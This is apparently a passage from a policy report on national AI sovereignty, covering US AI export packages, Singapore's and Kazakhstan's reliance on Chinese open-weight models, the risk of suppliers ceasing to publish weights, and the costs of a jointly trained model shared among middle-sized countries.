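The US government wants these countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages assembled by groups of American companies. A full package includes chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans, guarantees and other export finance.

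A complete American AI package could be a good offer for a country with little money and few engineers. The country could get a working system from one seller, with American credit, instead of assembling chips, software and models itself. But the package also makes the buyer dependent on one country for all of these. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS argue that many governments want to define AI sovereignty for themselves and have little interest in Washington's definition, according to Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

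Recent American policy has made the offer harder to sell. In late June the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its bloc for AI and chip supply chains, while customers abroad still could not use Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) blames an export policy that sets access to advanced models "on the fly". The November chip rule then imposed licence requirements on Singapore, Malaysia and other countries of the kind the program needs as customers.

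CNAS concludes that full adoption of American technology abroad is neither a realistic nor a wise goal, and advises Washington to make access predictable and help countries build their own capacity. One step would be to include open weights, such as Ergo's, in the packages. The buyer would then keep a working model whatever a later administration decided, though it would still need American chips to expand.

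### When a supplier stops publishing

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen tomorrow, the models Singapore has already built on it would keep working as they do now. How quickly they became outdated would depend on their use. A model that translates tax forms would be nearly as useful in three years, except where laws or vocabulary had changed. A model that writes software would fall behind with each new release. An agent that reads emails from strangers would become less safe, because attackers would keep finding new ways to hijack it and Alibaba would no longer supply a better-protected version.

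Singapore could also change suppliers, as it has before. Adapting another model would require only inexpensive computing, but AI Singapore would have to repeat its tests, and every agency with software built on the old model would have to check that the software still worked. Replacing one supplier would therefore take months of work. If Singapore lost all its suppliers, it would have an ageing copy of a model and no experience of training a replacement.

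Many national projects had started from Llama, so Meta nearly put their dependence to the test when it initially kept Muse Spark closed. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reported Meta's statement that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and predicted that many national projects would have to look elsewhere if Meta stayed closed. Meta later published Muse Spark Open, so the projects had to wait but did not have to switch to another developer's models. No government had any say in either decision.

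China's draft export controls raise the same worry about Qwen. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published after the draft appeared in October, Chilukuri saw signs that China may be moving away from its long support for open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

The draft is a smaller threat to national projects than to companies that use Chinese flagship models. Its size threshold is about 74 times the size of the Qwen model on which Singapore built its latest Sea-Lion model. The draft's other tests could still cover a small model, but most models that governments adapt would probably fall outside it. Similarly, Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed this spring, but Singapore built on the small open one within weeks.

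Kazakhstan may be more exposed. According to CNAS, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help with Kazakhstan's national model, which was reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base. Kazakhstan therefore can't count on downloading the next version from a public website, and a private transfer of restricted technology would need an ordinary Chinese licence.

Weights are also only part of a working system. Lawfare compares Chinese open models to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to developing countries, which led buyers into a network of related products. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits a country that also buys Chinese chips and cloud services, but it fits Singapore poorly because Sea-Lion runs on ordinary hardware and can move to Gemma.

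### Could middle-sized countries build a model together?

Countries that fear both American and Chinese suppliers could share the cost of a model. The computing for a family of models as good as the best Chinese open ones might cost about $350 million a year, based on the rough estimate used earlier for an American programme. Ten countries splitting this equally would each pay $35 million, not much more than the rental value of the Swiss programme's first allocation of chip time. Salaries and data would add a lot, but a group that included, say, France, Germany, South Korea and Canada could afford the total.

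Most existing cooperation does not include joint training. France and Germany have partnered with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring European AI into both countries' public administrations, according to the German digital ministry, BMDS. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes shared hosting for the Swiss model Apertus, which ran on 20 clusters of chips in more than five countries at its launch. These arrangements spread the cost of using a model but leave one company or country in charge of making it.

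The hardest objection to answer is that better models are already free. A finance minister would have to explain why the country should pay $35 million a year for a model that may be worse than Kimi and could be downloaded anyway if the other nine countries paid and published the weights. If the group kept the weights private to prevent countries from using the model without paying, it would lose the outside developers who improve open models, and its members would have to trust one another with the copies.

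The members would be protected if American and Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, because they would already have a team able to train the next one. No country can assemble such a team in the few months before its old model becomes outdated. This is a good reason to maintain a research group, data and chips. It is a weaker reason to try to match the most advanced models every year, because a group that can train a decent model can probably improve if it has to.

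Speed is the other difficulty, given Moonshot's six-month cycle. France had no national AI coordinator for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026, and Valentin, citing the national audit court, says nobody steered the country's strategy in that time. Ten governments would probably be even slower if they had to agree on each training run and on how much Korean, French or Arabic text to include. They would do better to give one laboratory a fixed budget for several years and let it decide, with each member entitled to a full copy of the weights, data and code. Even then, the laboratory would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and the US government could require a licence for them.
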